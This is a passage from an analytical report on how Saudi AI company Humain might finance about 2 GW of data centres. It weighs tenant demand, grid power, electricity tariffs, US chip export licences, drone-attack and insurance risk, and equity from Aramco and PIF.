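It is also unclear whether Together AI will use capacity Humain has already ordered. Humain expects its existing sites to reach a combined 250 MW by early 2027, according to Techstrong.it, and MIS is building 250 MW for it. Together AI's announcement describes its 250 MW data centre as new. If Together AI is moving into the MIS buildings, Humain has found a user for them. If it needs another 250 MW, Humain has to pay for a second set of buildings while most of the first set has no announced tenant. Humain's joint venture with AMD and Cisco is planning another 250 MW from 2027, as Fierce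 Network's *HUMAIN taps AMD, Cisco and Together AI* reported, but this would add supply rather than a customer.

The gap is much smaller if the Goldman package is for a first phase. The MIS contract and the first 100 MW at Al Sa'ad come to 350 MW. Firm take-or-pay contracts with the unnamed American customer, AWS and xAI's first stage, assuming they are separate, would cover 150 MW of that. A minimum payment from Together AI could cover the rest. A lender would value one or two of these announcements becoming enforceable contracts more than another 500 MW of framework agreements.

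Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, described much stronger demand in August 2025, when he said the company had sold out all its existing data centres and those under construction, according to Semafor's *PIF's AI unit has already sold out its data center capacity*. Humain had not disclosed how much capacity that was, and it had not yet ordered any of the MIS buildings. Much of its business at the time was inference, which means running finished AI models for users, on chips from the American company Groq. Inference customers often pay by use and can leave quickly, so full data centres in 2025 are modest evidence of demand for long leases in 2028.

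### Humain's money behind its customers

Humain says it invested $3 billion in xAI in early 2026 and received SpaceX shares when xAI and SpaceX merged. It described the investment as building on its 500 MW partnership with xAI. The worry is that Humain is funding the rent xAI pays it. Together AI expects its site to gross $20 million per megawatt a year. At that rate, $3 billion would pay for xAI's first 50 MW for three years.

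This worry is easy to overstate in xAI's case, because SpaceX could pay the rent without Humain's help. Humain's money was part of a $20 billion fundraising, and its stake came to about 0.24% of a company worth $1.25 trillion, EnterpriseAM reported. But the investment weakens the deal as evidence of demand, because xAI may have agreed to the Saudi project partly to get the money. It also concentrates Humain's risk, since in an AI downturn Humain could lose rent from xAI just as its SpaceX shares fell.

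Together AI has a similar connection. Aramco Ventures, the oil company's venture capital arm, led Together AI's $800 million fundraising in July 2026, Middle East AI News reported. Together AI announced its deal with Humain the following month, and Aramco bought into Humain in November. Together AI is much smaller than SpaceX, so the Saudi money matters more to its ability to pay.

These connections are deliberate. Amin said that Humain's planned $10 billion venture fund would invest only in companies that agree to use Saudi data centres or employ people in the kingdom (Hancock, 2026, *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment*). Mohammed Soliman of the consultancy McLarty Associates called this "industrial policy in a venture wrapper". A lender who wants to know what the market will pay has to give less weight to rent from any tenant that received an investment along with its lease. The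 approach may still be a sensible way to start an industry, and chipmakers and cloud companies have also invested in their own customers.

The Saudi state and Aramco are both creditworthy, but neither would negotiate with Humain as an unrelated company would. A rent above the market rate would be a subsidy that a future minister or chief executive could end. It would also prolong Humain's dependence on state money, which PIF wants to reduce. A rent below the market rate would fill the building without bringing in enough cash to repay the loan. Lenders usually have an independent valuer check the rent, and they test whether the project could still repay the loan at market prices.

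Some capacity will have no outside customer. Humain trains and runs its ALLaM models on its own computers, and Nexithon Technologies notes that Humain has not disclosed whether it charges itself market rates. When one part of Humain pays another, the group has no more cash than before. Humain is also keeping 20 MW of the new Nvidia order for its cloud business. That capacity is slightly more useful for repaying debt because the cloud business can rent it to others, though probably on shorter contracts than a hyperscaler would sign for a whole building.

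### Whether outside customers will come

The best argument for Humain is that the world is short of computing. SemiAnalysis' *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* estimates that Microsoft alone has contracted more than 10 GW through leases, construction and power deals, about $300 billion of new commitments. Building in the United States is also getting harder. In a Gallup poll cited in Gizmodo's *Fleeing Data Center Backlash at Home, American AI Startup Sets Up Shop*, 48% of Americans strongly opposed new data centres in their area and 7% strongly favoured them. Together AI's chief executive, Vipul Prakash, gave local opposition as a reason for looking abroad. Saudi Arabia has land and power, and its local councils are unlikely to stop a project backed by the crown prince.

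Alvarez & Marsal makes a case more specific to Saudi Arabia in a report that Hancock summarised. The kingdom has 12 watts of data centre capacity per person, against around 50 in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United States. Government bodies must consider cloud services first, and data protection rules favour keeping information in the country. Hyperscalers increasingly lease in new markets instead of building, and AI work goes where power is cheap. The firm calls the Saudi market "a build-out waiting to be financed" and estimates that it will need up to $42 billion by 2030, of which $32 billion would be debt.

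Alvarez & Marsal sells advice on raising that kind of debt, so it gains if lenders and developers find the case convincing. Its estimate also assumes developers deliver only about half the capacity they have announced.

The per-person figure is the weakest part of the argument. Official data put Saudi capacity at 467 MW in early 2026, so reaching 50 watts per person would take roughly another 1.5 GW, while Humain alone wants 3 GW by 2030. The comparison also depends on data centres mainly serving the people who live near them, which is untrue of the United States and of Humain. Semafor reported that only about 1% of Humain's customers for AI processing were in Saudi Arabia.

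Rules that keep data in the country create more dependable demand, but Humain has to share it with AWS and Microsoft. AWS is opening Saudi data centres in December 2026 as part of an investment of more than $5.3 billion, according to MCIT, the Saudi communications ministry. Microsoft (2026) said customers could use its Saudi data centres from the fourth quarter of 2026. A ministry that must keep its data in the country can choose either company. Both may lease some of their buildings, so the claim about leasing could still be right, but neither has announced a large lease from Humain.

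Humain also has rivals for AI customers. MIS, its main builder, is spending $1.2 billion to expand its own competing data centres to 192 MW. The Emirati company G42 was already building 1 GW of capacity for OpenAI in late 2025, as SpaceDaily reported, and it can buy American chips more easily than Humain. If too many Gulf developers build before they have tenants, rents will fall for all of them. Semafor cited a warning from the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson that Saudi Arabia could repeat China's data centre boom, in which nearly 80% of computing power went unused.

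Security risks in the region may deter the customers with the best credit, who can go elsewhere. Hancock expected long-term contracts to be hard to win after drones hit AWS data centres in the UAE in March 2026. Companies that come can ask for shorter contracts, lower rents or a right to leave if fighting resumes. Humain may have to agree to fill its buildings, but each concession reduces the amount a bank will lend against the contract.

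## Securing power, chip licences and protection against war damage

A customer contract is worth little to a lender if the data centre has no electricity or chips, or if a drone strike could close it. The Saudi grid operator decides when Humain gets power, the US government decides which chips it may buy, and neither Humain nor the Saudi government can rule out an attack from Iran. By early December 2026 Humain had a cooperation agreement for power in Riyadh and American approval for the equivalent of up to 35,000 chips, about 4% to 6% of what 2 GW of data centres would hold. It had not disclosed any war insurance.

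### Getting a grid connection

A developer first tells the grid operator how much power it needs, where and by when. The operator studies whether its lines and substations can carry the load, and what it would have to build if they cannot. The two then sign a connection agreement that sets the capacity, the date and each side's share of the cost. The last step is to build and test the substation. In Saudi Arabia, the electricity regulator and the Ministry of Energy set the rules, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Saudi Arabia's Data Centre Expansion*, and National Grid SA runs the transmission lines.

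The communications ministry (MCIT) advertises target times for AI projects in *KSA's National Service Catalogue for AI Data Centers* (2026). It offers land within two months of a request, a building permit two months after the developer submits a master plan, and a working site with a full grid connection in less than 27 to 30 months. It also offers temporary power, apparently within six months, so that construction can begin.

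These are sales targets, and even if everyone meets them, they fit badly with Humain's schedule. MIS has 12 months to finish its first building, less than half the time the ministry allows for a full connection. Humain promises 1 GW at Al Sa'ad by 2027, but construction there began in March 2026, and a wait of 27 to 30 months from then would end between June and September 2028. Humain may have applied earlier. If it applied in May 2025, the month it launched, power would arrive between August and November 2027, just in time.

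Saudi Arabia as a whole has enough electricity. MCIT counts 12.8 GW of available capacity, and 2 GW of computers would need about a fifth of that (2.4 to 2.8 GW with cooling, at Epoch AI's ratios). But not all of the available capacity is near Riyadh, and other users want it too. *AI and Energy* (Alshehri, AlFattani and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Saudi energy think tank KAPSARC, estimates that data centres used 0.85% of the kingdom's electricity in 2024 and could use 11.6% by 2030 if growth is fast. It also warns of local bottlenecks.

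A lender would want to see a signed connection agreement that states the capacity, the connection date and the compensation due if the grid operator is late. It would also want proof that the substation is live before the first rent is due. Greenberg Traurig adds curtailment, which is the operator's right to cut a customer's supply when power is short. If Humain promises a tenant uninterrupted power but the grid operator owes nothing for a cut, Humain has to compensate the tenant itself.

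At the LEAP conference in August 2026, Humain agreed with National Grid SA to cooperate on supplying power to an AI data centre in Riyadh, according to OGN's *Saudi Energy signs three agreements to support AI, data centre growth*. Neither side seems to have published a connection date. Infra's loan for power lines is better evidence that work will go ahead, but it covers connections for only up to 1 GW, half of what the package needs.

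Nexithon Technologies points out that the same lender is financing chips for only about 25 MW. It concludes that grid connections will soon be scarcer than chips, but a simpler explanation is that substations have to come first because they take years to build and last for decades, whereas chips lose value while they wait for power.

### Whether cheap electricity is a real advantage

Saudi Arabia has a special electricity price for cloud computing of 0.18 riyals (4.8 US cents) per kilowatt-hour. This is about 30% below the average Saudi business price of 6.9 cents that GlobalPetrolPrices' *Saudi Arabia electricity prices* gives for June 2025. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia reduces power tariff to boost cloud computing* (2021) reported that the Council of Ministers had approved a reduced tariff for cloud companies that year.

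The table compares the cloud tariff with two others from Saudi Electricity Company's *Bills and Consumption* and with an American price. The comparison is for a hypothetical site that draws 100 MW from the grid at all hours, or 876 million kWh a year. The American price is a round number close to the average for industrial users, and prices vary widely between states.

| Tariff | Price per kWh | Yearly bill for 100 MW |
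|---|---|---|
| Saudi heavy user on the transmission grid | 12 halalas (3.2 cents) | $28 million |
| Saudi cloud computing | 18 halalas (4.8 cents) | $42 million |
| Saudi commercial, above 6,000 kWh a month | 32 halalas (8.5 cents) | $75 million |
| US industrial user, approximate | 8 cents | $70 million |

At the cloud tariff, the site's power would cost about $28 million a year less than in the United States. If the 100 MW covered only the computers, cooling could add up to 40% to both power bills and raise the saving to as much as $39 million.

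That is a small advantage for a business with such high capital costs. Epoch AI estimates that 100 MW costs about $850 million a year to own and run, so a saving of $28 million is roughly 3%. If Humain borrowed 70% of the $3.8 billion capital cost of 100 MW, including chips, one extra percentage point of interest would come to $27 million in the first year. If lenders charged that much more because of the war or uncertain chip licences, Humain would lose almost the whole benefit of cheap power.

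Alshehri and colleagues also found that utilisation and hardware efficiency affect the cost of a Saudi data centre more than the electricity tariff does. Based on Epoch AI's figure, leaving 5% of a Saudi site idle wastes about as much money as the site's entire electricity bill.

Getting power sooner could be worth much more than getting it cheaply. Together AI expects revenue of $20 million per megawatt a year, which is $167 million a month for 100 MW. One month's delay would lose as much revenue as six years of cheap electricity would save. Even at a quarter of that revenue, a month's delay would cancel about a year and a half of savings. In the busiest American markets, developers can wait several years for a connection. If Saudi Arabia really can connect a large site in 30 months, that speed is a better reason to build there than cheap electricity.

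Humain also has to qualify for the tariff. The communications regulator, CST, issues a statement that a company meets the requirements, which Humain could show lenders as proof. Under CST's *Request Electrical Tariff*, a company needs a cloud computing licence or registration, separate accounts and separate meters. Electricity must make up more than 20% of its operating costs, and its load factor (average load divided by peak load) must be at least 80% over the year.

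A new data centre could easily fail the load-factor test. If demand rises steadily from zero to 100 MW over the first year, the average is 50 MW and the load factor is 50%. Electricity would then cost about $16 million more that year at the ordinary commercial price than at the cloud tariff. An AI data centre might also fail the 20% test, because chips are so expensive that electricity falls far below 20% of operating costs if those include the chips' yearly loss in value. A landlord that only leases buildings may not count as a cloud company, in which case its tenants might have to apply.

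Whether the price lasts depends partly on politics. New gas-fired plants at Rumah and Nairiyah will sell electricity to the state buyer for 4.5 to 4.6 cents per kWh over 25 years, according to MEED's *Rumah and Nairiyah tariffs set precedent*. The cloud tariff is barely higher than this price, which excludes transmission, and the 12-halala tariff is well below it. New wind power is far cheaper, with a record low of 1.33 cents per kWh at the Dawadmi project, Zawya reported, but wind alone cannot supply a steady load.

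The government can therefore keep the tariff low only by blending in cheap renewables or bearing some of the cost. It has recently raised other prices. In May 2025 the power company added 2 halalas per kWh for industrial, commercial and agricultural firms that do not qualify as heavy users (Saudi Electricity Company, 2025). MCIT offers AI data centres a tariff locked in for 15 years, longer than most loans would run. A lender would want the supply contract to include this promise and state the price, because the ministry's catalogue does not give one.

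### American licences for Humain's chips

Humain needs US government permission to buy advanced AI chips from Nvidia, AMD or Qualcomm. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, wrote a worldwide licence requirement for them. Until November 2026 it enforced the requirement only for certain groups of countries, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Saudi Arabia is in one of these groups, D:4, which covers countries that raise missile technology concerns.

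American export controls still apply after delivery if the chips move to another country or to a new user in the same country. A lender that repossessed Humain's chips would probably need American permission to sell them, even to another Saudi company, so they are weaker collateral in Saudi Arabia than in the United States.

In November 2025, in the week of the crown prince's visit to Washington, the US government approved Humain's purchase of chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. G42 received the same allowance. Newsio's *U.S. greenlights AI chip exports to Gulf tech giants* (2025) valued the chips at about $1 billion.

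The US approval of Nvidia chip exports to Humain came with strict security and reporting requirements, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE's G42*. American law keeps individual export licences confidential, so a lender would have to ask Humain for a copy. The lender would check how many chips the licence allows, at which sites and for which users, when it expires, and what happens if Humain breaks a condition.

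The allowance of 35,000 chips is small compared with Humain's plans. The Blackwell chips in its latest order use 2.3 kilowatts each, and at that rate 35,000 would use about 82 MW. Filling 2 GW would take roughly 600,000 to 860,000 chips, depending on the model. Humain's announced supply deals are on this larger scale.

| Supplier | Announced | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | May 2025 | Up to 500 MW over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s |
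| Nvidia | November 2025 | Up to 600,000 GPUs over three years, in Saudi Arabia and the United States |
| Nvidia | October 2026 | Up to 84 MW, or about 27,000 GPUs |
| AMD | By November 2025 | Up to 1 GW by 2030 |
| Qualcomm | By November 2025 | 200 MW |

Some of these figures probably overlap. EconoTimes noted that Humain had not said whether the October 2026 order counts towards its earlier targets. That order starts with 14 MW of Blackwell chips, which Humain planned to begin installing in the last quarter of 2026. The other 70 MW, of newer Vera Rubin chips, is due in 2027 and still needs final agreements.

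It is unclear whether the existing approval covers even the October order. The 27,000 chips are within the limit on their own, but adding the 18,000 from the first Nvidia deal brings the total to 45,000, which exceeds it. The limit is also stated in "equivalent" chips, so if the licence measures computing power, a faster chip uses up more of the allowance. If each Vera Rubin chip counted as two GB300s, for example, the 21,000 in the order would count as 42,000, which is over the limit. The 120,000 chips that Humain has promised Together AI are more than three times the limit even if each counts only once. Unless Humain has privately received further licences or American customers obtain their own, most of the chips in its plans still need approval.

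BIS has also begun to control who uses the chips. Until November 2026 it did not treat renting out computing over the internet as an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could therefore rent them abroad.

The new rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence for chips if the seller knows they will go into a data centre that supplies a significant amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose parent is based in one of those countries. The threshold is low, at roughly 760 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, or about 1 MW. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS counts data centres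 that work as one network together, and the rule also applies if an operator takes on such customers after the chips arrive. Operators that already have such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

Nothing public suggests that Humain serves Chinese companies on this scale. But nearly all its customers for AI processing in 2025 were outside Saudi Arabia, so it needs to know who owns them. One mistake about ownership could put its future chip supply at risk, including chips for tenants who had done nothing wrong. Greenberg Traurig expects contracts for such hardware to give stronger rights to inspect, reclaim and terminate than an ordinary data centre lease. A bank would probably want similar rights in the loan agreement.

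### The UAE's A:5 status and the case for American investors

The UAE now has easier access to American technology than Saudi Arabia does. In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE from group D:4 to A:5, the group that gets the most favourable treatment under American export rules, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*. Saudi Arabia did not have A:5 status in September, Hancock reported, and there was no sign by early December that this had changed.

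A:5 status alone does not let a country buy AI chips freely. According to the Federal Register, BIS kept the licence requirement for the UAE but exempted certain buyers. These include Emirati government agencies (but not state-owned companies), G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies, among them Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The exemption for G42 and Core42 ends on 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must become American companies by then or apply again.

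If Washington copied this arrangement for Saudi Arabia, Humain's tenants could benefit before Humain did. Amazon and xAI could bring chips to Riyadh without a licence, but BIS would have to add Humain to the list by name because it belongs to PIF and Aramco. Under the Emirati rule, a company can ask to be added, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide.

Mohammed Soliman of McLarty Associates told Hancock that outside capital "and a possible American majority" are how G42 and Humain can keep their access to American chips under these rules. In his view, Humain is bringing in investors to pay for construction and to prepare for an arrangement like G42's.

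He is probably right about G42, which has held early talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. The Emirati rule gives G42 a deadline to become American, and a sale is an obvious way to do that. But selling a minority stake to American investors would not make Humain an American company, and Aramco's purchase of 49% in November left almost all of Humain in Saudi hands. Given that purchase, it seems unlikely that Humain was preparing for American ownership.

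Politics seems to have mattered more than ownership so far. Washington approved Humain's 35,000 chips while PIF controlled the company. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) describes that sale as part of the Trump administration's "Compute Diplomacy". The official reasons for the UAE's upgrade were its defence partnership with the United States and its support in the war against Iran (BIS, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE*, 2026). PIF's wish to spend less is also enough to explain why Humain wants investors.

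American shareholders might still help by lobbying for Humain or reassuring officials about its security. American tenants would probably help more, because BIS has already shown that it will exempt large American technology companies, and because tenants would also pay rent.

### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the US-Israeli war on Iran began, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the UAE. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS reported structural damage, power loss and, in some places, water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune (2026). Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that the company expected a "prolonged" recovery. Services were still not back to normal on 11 March.

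AWS has data centres all over the world, so it moved work from the damaged sites to other regions. Nearly all of Humain's data centres are in Saudi Arabia, and the ones Goldman is advising on would be around Riyadh. A tenant that had to leave Riyadh quickly would probably move to a competitor and might not come back. Humain also wants to put 6 GW on a single campus, Al Sa'ad, which would concentrate the risk further.

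Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps said it had targeted the Bahrain site because the site handled work for the US military. Lenders most want American hyperscalers as tenants, but those tenants may therefore make a data centre more likely to be attacked.

### What insurance and force majeure clauses cover

Ordinary property insurance excludes war, so an owner who wants protection has to buy a separate political violence policy that includes it. Such a policy pays to repair or replace whatever an attack damages. Cover for lost rent costs extra and usually pays only after physical damage, so it would not help if a frightened tenant left an intact building. Many of these policies last only a year, so a bank with a ten-year loan cannot be sure that Humain will still find cover at a reasonable price in year four. MIGA, the World Bank Group's political risk insurer, offers longer cover, but only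 to foreign investors and lenders, so a Saudi bank lending at home could not use it.

Humain's premiums are not public. At an illustrative rate of 0.5% a year, insuring 100 MW of data centres with chips, worth $3.8 billion, would cost $19 million a year, two-thirds of the yearly saving from Saudi electricity. Covering all 2 GW would take $76 billion of insurance, probably far more than private insurers would risk in one city. Lenders might instead accept enough cover for the worst likely attack and ask PIF or the Saudi government to bear the remaining risk.

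The war-damage insurance policy is the document to ask for. It should cover at least the outstanding debt and pay the lenders before Humain. A payout alone would not restore the business quickly, because Humain would have to order new chips, wait for them and possibly obtain another export licence.

A force majeure clause excuses a company from its obligations when an event outside its control prevents it from meeting them. The clause sets out who bears a loss but provides no money to cover it. If an attack stopped work on a building, MIS would get more time and Humain would wait longer for its rent. If an attack closed a finished data centre, Humain would not owe its tenant damages for the outage, but the tenant would normally stop paying rent, and could cancel if the closure lasted too long.

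Loan agreements rarely excuse repayments in this way. If a data centre normally has 130 million riyals a year to cover 100 million in debt payments, losing six months' rent would leave it 35 million short for the year. Lenders therefore often ask for a reserve account holding several months of repayments, or for a promise from the owners to cover a shortfall.

The wording of the clause has mattered more since March 2026. Greenberg Traurig notes that outages may count as force majeure under the Saudi Civil Transactions Law or under the contract's own terms. Force majeure often depends on whether the parties could have foreseen the event, and it would now be hard to argue that nobody could foresee a drone attack on a Gulf data centre. A contract that names such attacks avoids this argument. It should also cover damage to the grid, since a strike on a substation could shut down an undamaged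 data centre.

### Who has gone ahead since the war

No investor or customer seems to have publicly suspended a Humain project because of the war. In May 2026 Maccioni wrote that the fighting had created uncertainty about investment in the region, but he did not name a company that had pulled back. The lack of announcements is weak evidence that none has, because a company that decides against Riyadh has no reason to publicise it.

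AWS's behaviour is more informative, because it suffered the damage in March and in August still promised capacity at its joint site with Humain. Together AI announced its Saudi project the same month. MEED reported that Humain and DataVolt had begun building at Oxagon by the start of September, and Nebius signed up there in October. Neither Together AI nor Nebius is publicly known to be bound to pay. Oxagon is on the Red Sea, much farther from Iran than Riyadh, so investment there is a poor guide to how companies see the risk in the capital.

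Humain told Bloomberg in September that its timetable was on track despite the war, according to Hancock. But its targets are for 2030 and 2034, so it could lose a year to the war and still claim to be on track. Lenders would learn more from whether MIS hands over the first 50 MW around March 2027, with a permanent power supply and chips that Humain has a licence to use.

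## Raising the equity

By early December 2026 Humain had one firm source of new equity, which is money that owners put into a company and don't have to be repaid. Aramco had agreed to contribute about 9.9 billion riyals ($2.6 billion) in cash during 2026. If lenders covered 70% of the cost of new data centres, the owners would have to add about 8.6 billion riyals to a loan of 20 billion. Aramco's cash would be just enough, but Humain has many other uses for it. An investment fund, a partnership with the data centre developer AirTrunk and a share listing could each bring in more, though none seems to have produced any money yet.

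### Why lenders want the owners' money first

Suppose a data centre costs 1 billion riyals, with 700 million from lenders and 300 million from the owners. If the finished building is worth only 800 million, the owners lose 200 million, but a sale would still repay the lenders in full. If the lenders had financed the whole cost, they would have borne that loss.

Lenders also care about who pays first. Suppose the builder goes bankrupt after spending 300 million riyals. If the owners paid first, the lenders have lost nothing. If each side paid its share of every bill, the lenders have put in 210 million and have a claim on a half-finished building. Owners who have spent their own 300 million also have a strong reason to finish the building when costs rise.

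Owners would rather put their money in after the lenders, because they can use it elsewhere in the meantime. Lenders sometimes agree to this if a bank guarantees the owners' share, and they might instead accept a written promise from owners as creditworthy as Aramco or PIF. They would also ask who pays if the project goes over budget. Normally the owners do, because the loan is a fixed sum.

### Why PIF does not pay for everything

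PIF manages around $910 billion, according to *Saudi Arabia’s $1trn wealth pot suffers an identity crisis* (2026). About 8% of that would cover the cost of all 2 GW, chips included, but much of PIF's wealth is in companies and building projects that it would have to sell or borrow against to raise the cash.

Those investments have also done badly by some measures. Tim Callen of the Arab Gulf States Institute (AGSI), a think tank in Washington, calculates that PIF lost 2.2% on its investments in 2024 and twice that in 2025, according to the same article. Over the two years it wrote down its assets by nearly $30 billion. In September 2026 its golf tour, LIV Golf, filed for bankruptcy. PIF has also had to prop up Lucid, an American maker of electric cars.

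PIF's own figures look much better. It made a net profit of $17 billion in 2025, more than double the year before, and has returned 5.8% a year since 2017, according to Arab News' *Public Investment Fund revenue rises 9% to $120bn* (2026). The two accounts probably measure different things, since PIF's profit includes the earnings of companies it controls, whereas Callen seems to measure the return on PIF's investments. Neither account gives PIF's spare cash, which would be more useful for Humain because PIF can't put a company's profit into Humain unless that company pays it out as a dividend.

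The giga-projects account for some of the damage. *Saudi's Humain is planning an IPO and a $2.5 billion fund* (Hancock, 2026) reports that PIF disclosed an $8 billion writedown on them in August 2025, which cut the projects' share of PIF's assets from 8% to 6%. The largest is NEOM, originally a $500 billion city in the desert, which Zawya describes as significantly scaled down. Its best-known part is The Line, a 170 km city for about 9 million people. PIF's governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, said he did not think it was important to have The Line by 2030, The National (2026) reported. Saudi Arabia has also given up hosting the 2029 Asian Winter Games at NEOM's unfinished ski resort, and Kazakhstan will host them instead, according to DW.

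In April 2026, PIF's board approved a strategy for 2026 to 2030. Under it, PIF wants higher returns and more private money after a decade of founding companies and giving them large amounts of capital, according to Arab News' *Public Investment Fund* (2026). This policy affects companies like Humain, which is new and needs tens of billions of dollars. Martin (2026), in *HUMAIN prepares to go public*, attributed PIF's pressure on its companies to a cash squeeze and falling returns.

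Some of PIF's strategy helps Humain. PIF plans to put 80% of its money into Saudi Arabia, and in its announcement Al-Rumayyan named AI among the strategic sectors it has invested in. He also mentioned Oxagon, where Humain is building with DataVolt, when discussing which projects are fundamental to NEOM. Finance Minister Mohammed Al-Jadaan was less encouraging, telling Bloomberg that a new five-year plan would concentrate on "tourism, manufacturing, logistics and energy", a list without AI. That is only one quotation, though, and AGSI's *Evaluating the PIF’s Financial Performance and New Strategic Direction* (2026) finds it unclear how PIF's strategy will work in practice. Humain can probably expect some more money from PIF, but it would be unwise to promise lenders an unlimited supply.

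The Saudi government has little to spare either. It expects to spend about 1.436 trillion riyals in 2026 and collect 1.191 trillion, leaving a deficit of 245 billion riyals ($65 billion), or 4.9% of GDP, according to Xinhua's *Saudi Arabia approves 2027 budget, projects narrower deficit* (2026). At Epoch AI's price, 2 GW with chips would cost about 285 billion riyals, more than the deficit. The government plans to cut the deficit to 191 billion riyals in 2027, even though military spending will rise by about 9 billion. It will offset a 31% rise in financing costs by cutting utility subsidies, according to MEED's *Saudi budget trims spending as debt costs climb* (2026). If the subsidy cuts extend to the cloud computing tariff, Humain will pay more for electricity.

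The government's finances are tight but not in crisis. About nine-tenths of its debt has a fixed interest rate, and more than half of the debt costs less than 3% a year. The state could still rescue Humain if it had to, but it has decided that companies building data centres should raise more of the money themselves.

### Where the equity could come from

If the owners put up 30% of the cost, 2 GW of data centres would require $6 billion from them for the buildings alone and nearly $23 billion with chips. Humain's possible sources of funding add up to much less than $23 billion, and not all of that money is equity.

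| Source | Announced amount | What the investor would own | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aramco | $2.6 billion in cash, plus other assets | 49% of Humain | Deal closed on 1 November; cash due during 2026 |
| PIF | No new cash announced | 51% of Humain | Wants its companies to use less state money |
| BSF Capital fund | $2.5 billion at first, possibly including debt | Probably stakes in data centres | No launch announced |
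| AirTrunk | About $3 billion at first | Probably stakes in joint data centres | Partnership announced; apparently not yet building |
| Share listing | Not given | Shares in Humain | Humain is hiring a team and aims to list by 2029 |

Humain has plenty of competition for outside investors. In May, Maccioni cited an International Energy Agency estimate that data centre investment will total $3.9 trillion from 2026 to 2030. Humain's 2 GW would account for only about 2% of that, so the world's investors could easily afford it. But they can also invest in American data centres with a hyperscaler as the tenant and no risk of drone attacks, so Humain has to offer a higher return or take on more of the risk itself.

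### Aramco's 49%

Aramco and PIF announced their agreement in October 2025 and closed it on 1 November 2026, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). In their joint statement, reproduced by Abdel Azim, the companies say the cash goes from Aramco to Humain. If PIF had instead sold some of its own shares, it would have received the money, and Humain would have had no more to spend on construction.

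Aramco is also contributing AI, computing and digital assets, but the companies did not put a value on them. If the cash alone had bought the 49%, Humain would be valued at about 20 billion riyals ($5.4 billion), and the other assets make the implied value higher. That value is a poor guide to what an outside investor would pay, because the Saudi state controls both shareholders and they did not have to agree a market price.

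Aramco can certainly afford its payment to Humain, which amounts to about 9% of the company's free cash flow for the third quarter of 2026. That cash flow was $28.2 billion, according to Xinhua's *Saudi Aramco's adjusted net income up 9 pct in Q3* (2026). Aramco is also doing better financially than the treasury. Its profit rose by 34.2% in the first nine months of the year, while the government's oil revenue fell by 1.3%, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *From Aramco's Profits to State Budget Revenue* (2026). In the third quarter, state oil revenue fell by about 23%.

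The deal therefore takes some of the burden off PIF, but hardly any off the state. Most of Aramco's dividends go to the government, and Aramco cannot pay out money it has invested in Humain. The deal still helps lenders, who can now ask a second rich shareholder for guarantees.

If Humain used all 9.9 billion riyals as the 30% equity share of new projects, the cash would support 33 billion riyals ($8.8 billion) of building:

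- 9.9 billion ÷ 0.30 = 33 billion riyals in total cost
- 33 billion − 9.9 billion = 23.1 billion riyals in loans

That would pay for 880 MW of buildings at $10 million per megawatt, or about 230 MW at Epoch AI's price, which includes chips.

Humain will not have all of the money available for this, because Aramco is investing in the whole company, which also has to pay staff, develop ALLaM and run its cloud business. The buildings Humain has already ordered from MIS cost about 8.8 billion riyals, nearly as much as Aramco is contributing. Humain could count its payments to MIS as equity if lenders agreed to finance those buildings, but that money would not be available for Al Sa'ad.

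Humain also needs money for its investments in other companies. Its $3 billion stake in xAI cost more than Aramco is paying in. Hancock reported that Amin has said Humain's $10 billion venture fund could launch at a larger size by the end of 2026. Humain is also planning a separate vehicle, Humain Limitless, to invest in Saudi AI companies. Other investors may supply most of that money, but they usually expect the company that starts a fund to put in some of its own.

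If half of Aramco's cash went into new data centres, it would support 16.5 billion riyals of projects, enough for 440 MW of buildings, or about 115 MW with chips included. The loans would come to 11.6 billion riyals, well short of the 20 billion that Maccioni's sources mentioned. Aramco's other assets could make up some of the difference, but only if a data centre needs them. Servers would count, but software for managing oil fields could not be used to pay for construction. Lenders would also ask for an independent valuation of the assets.

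A lender would want Humain to put the equity for each project in a separate account that could be used only for that project. It would also want to know about funding after 2026, because the joint statement gives no cash figure for later years.

### Outside money for individual data centres

Humain cannot sell many new shares in itself without changing who controls it. PIF owns 51%, so if Humain issued more than two new shares for every 100 existing ones and PIF bought none, PIF would lose its majority. Humain can avoid this by selling stakes in individual data centres, or in a fund that owns them. Investors would then share the rent from those buildings but have no claim on Humain's language models or venture investments, an arrangement many of them would probably prefer.

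Humain's more recent plan is to raise a fund. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Humain wanted an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors. The Riyadh investment bank BSF Capital would manage the fund and approach investors once the Capital Market Authority, the Saudi financial regulator, approved it, according to Middle East AI News's summary. The money would help finance the 250 MW that MIS is building, which could eventually grow to 1 GW, as Al-Eqtisadiah's *"هيوماين" السعودية تستهدف صندوقاً بـ2.5 مليار دولار لبناء مراكز بيانات* (2026) also reported.

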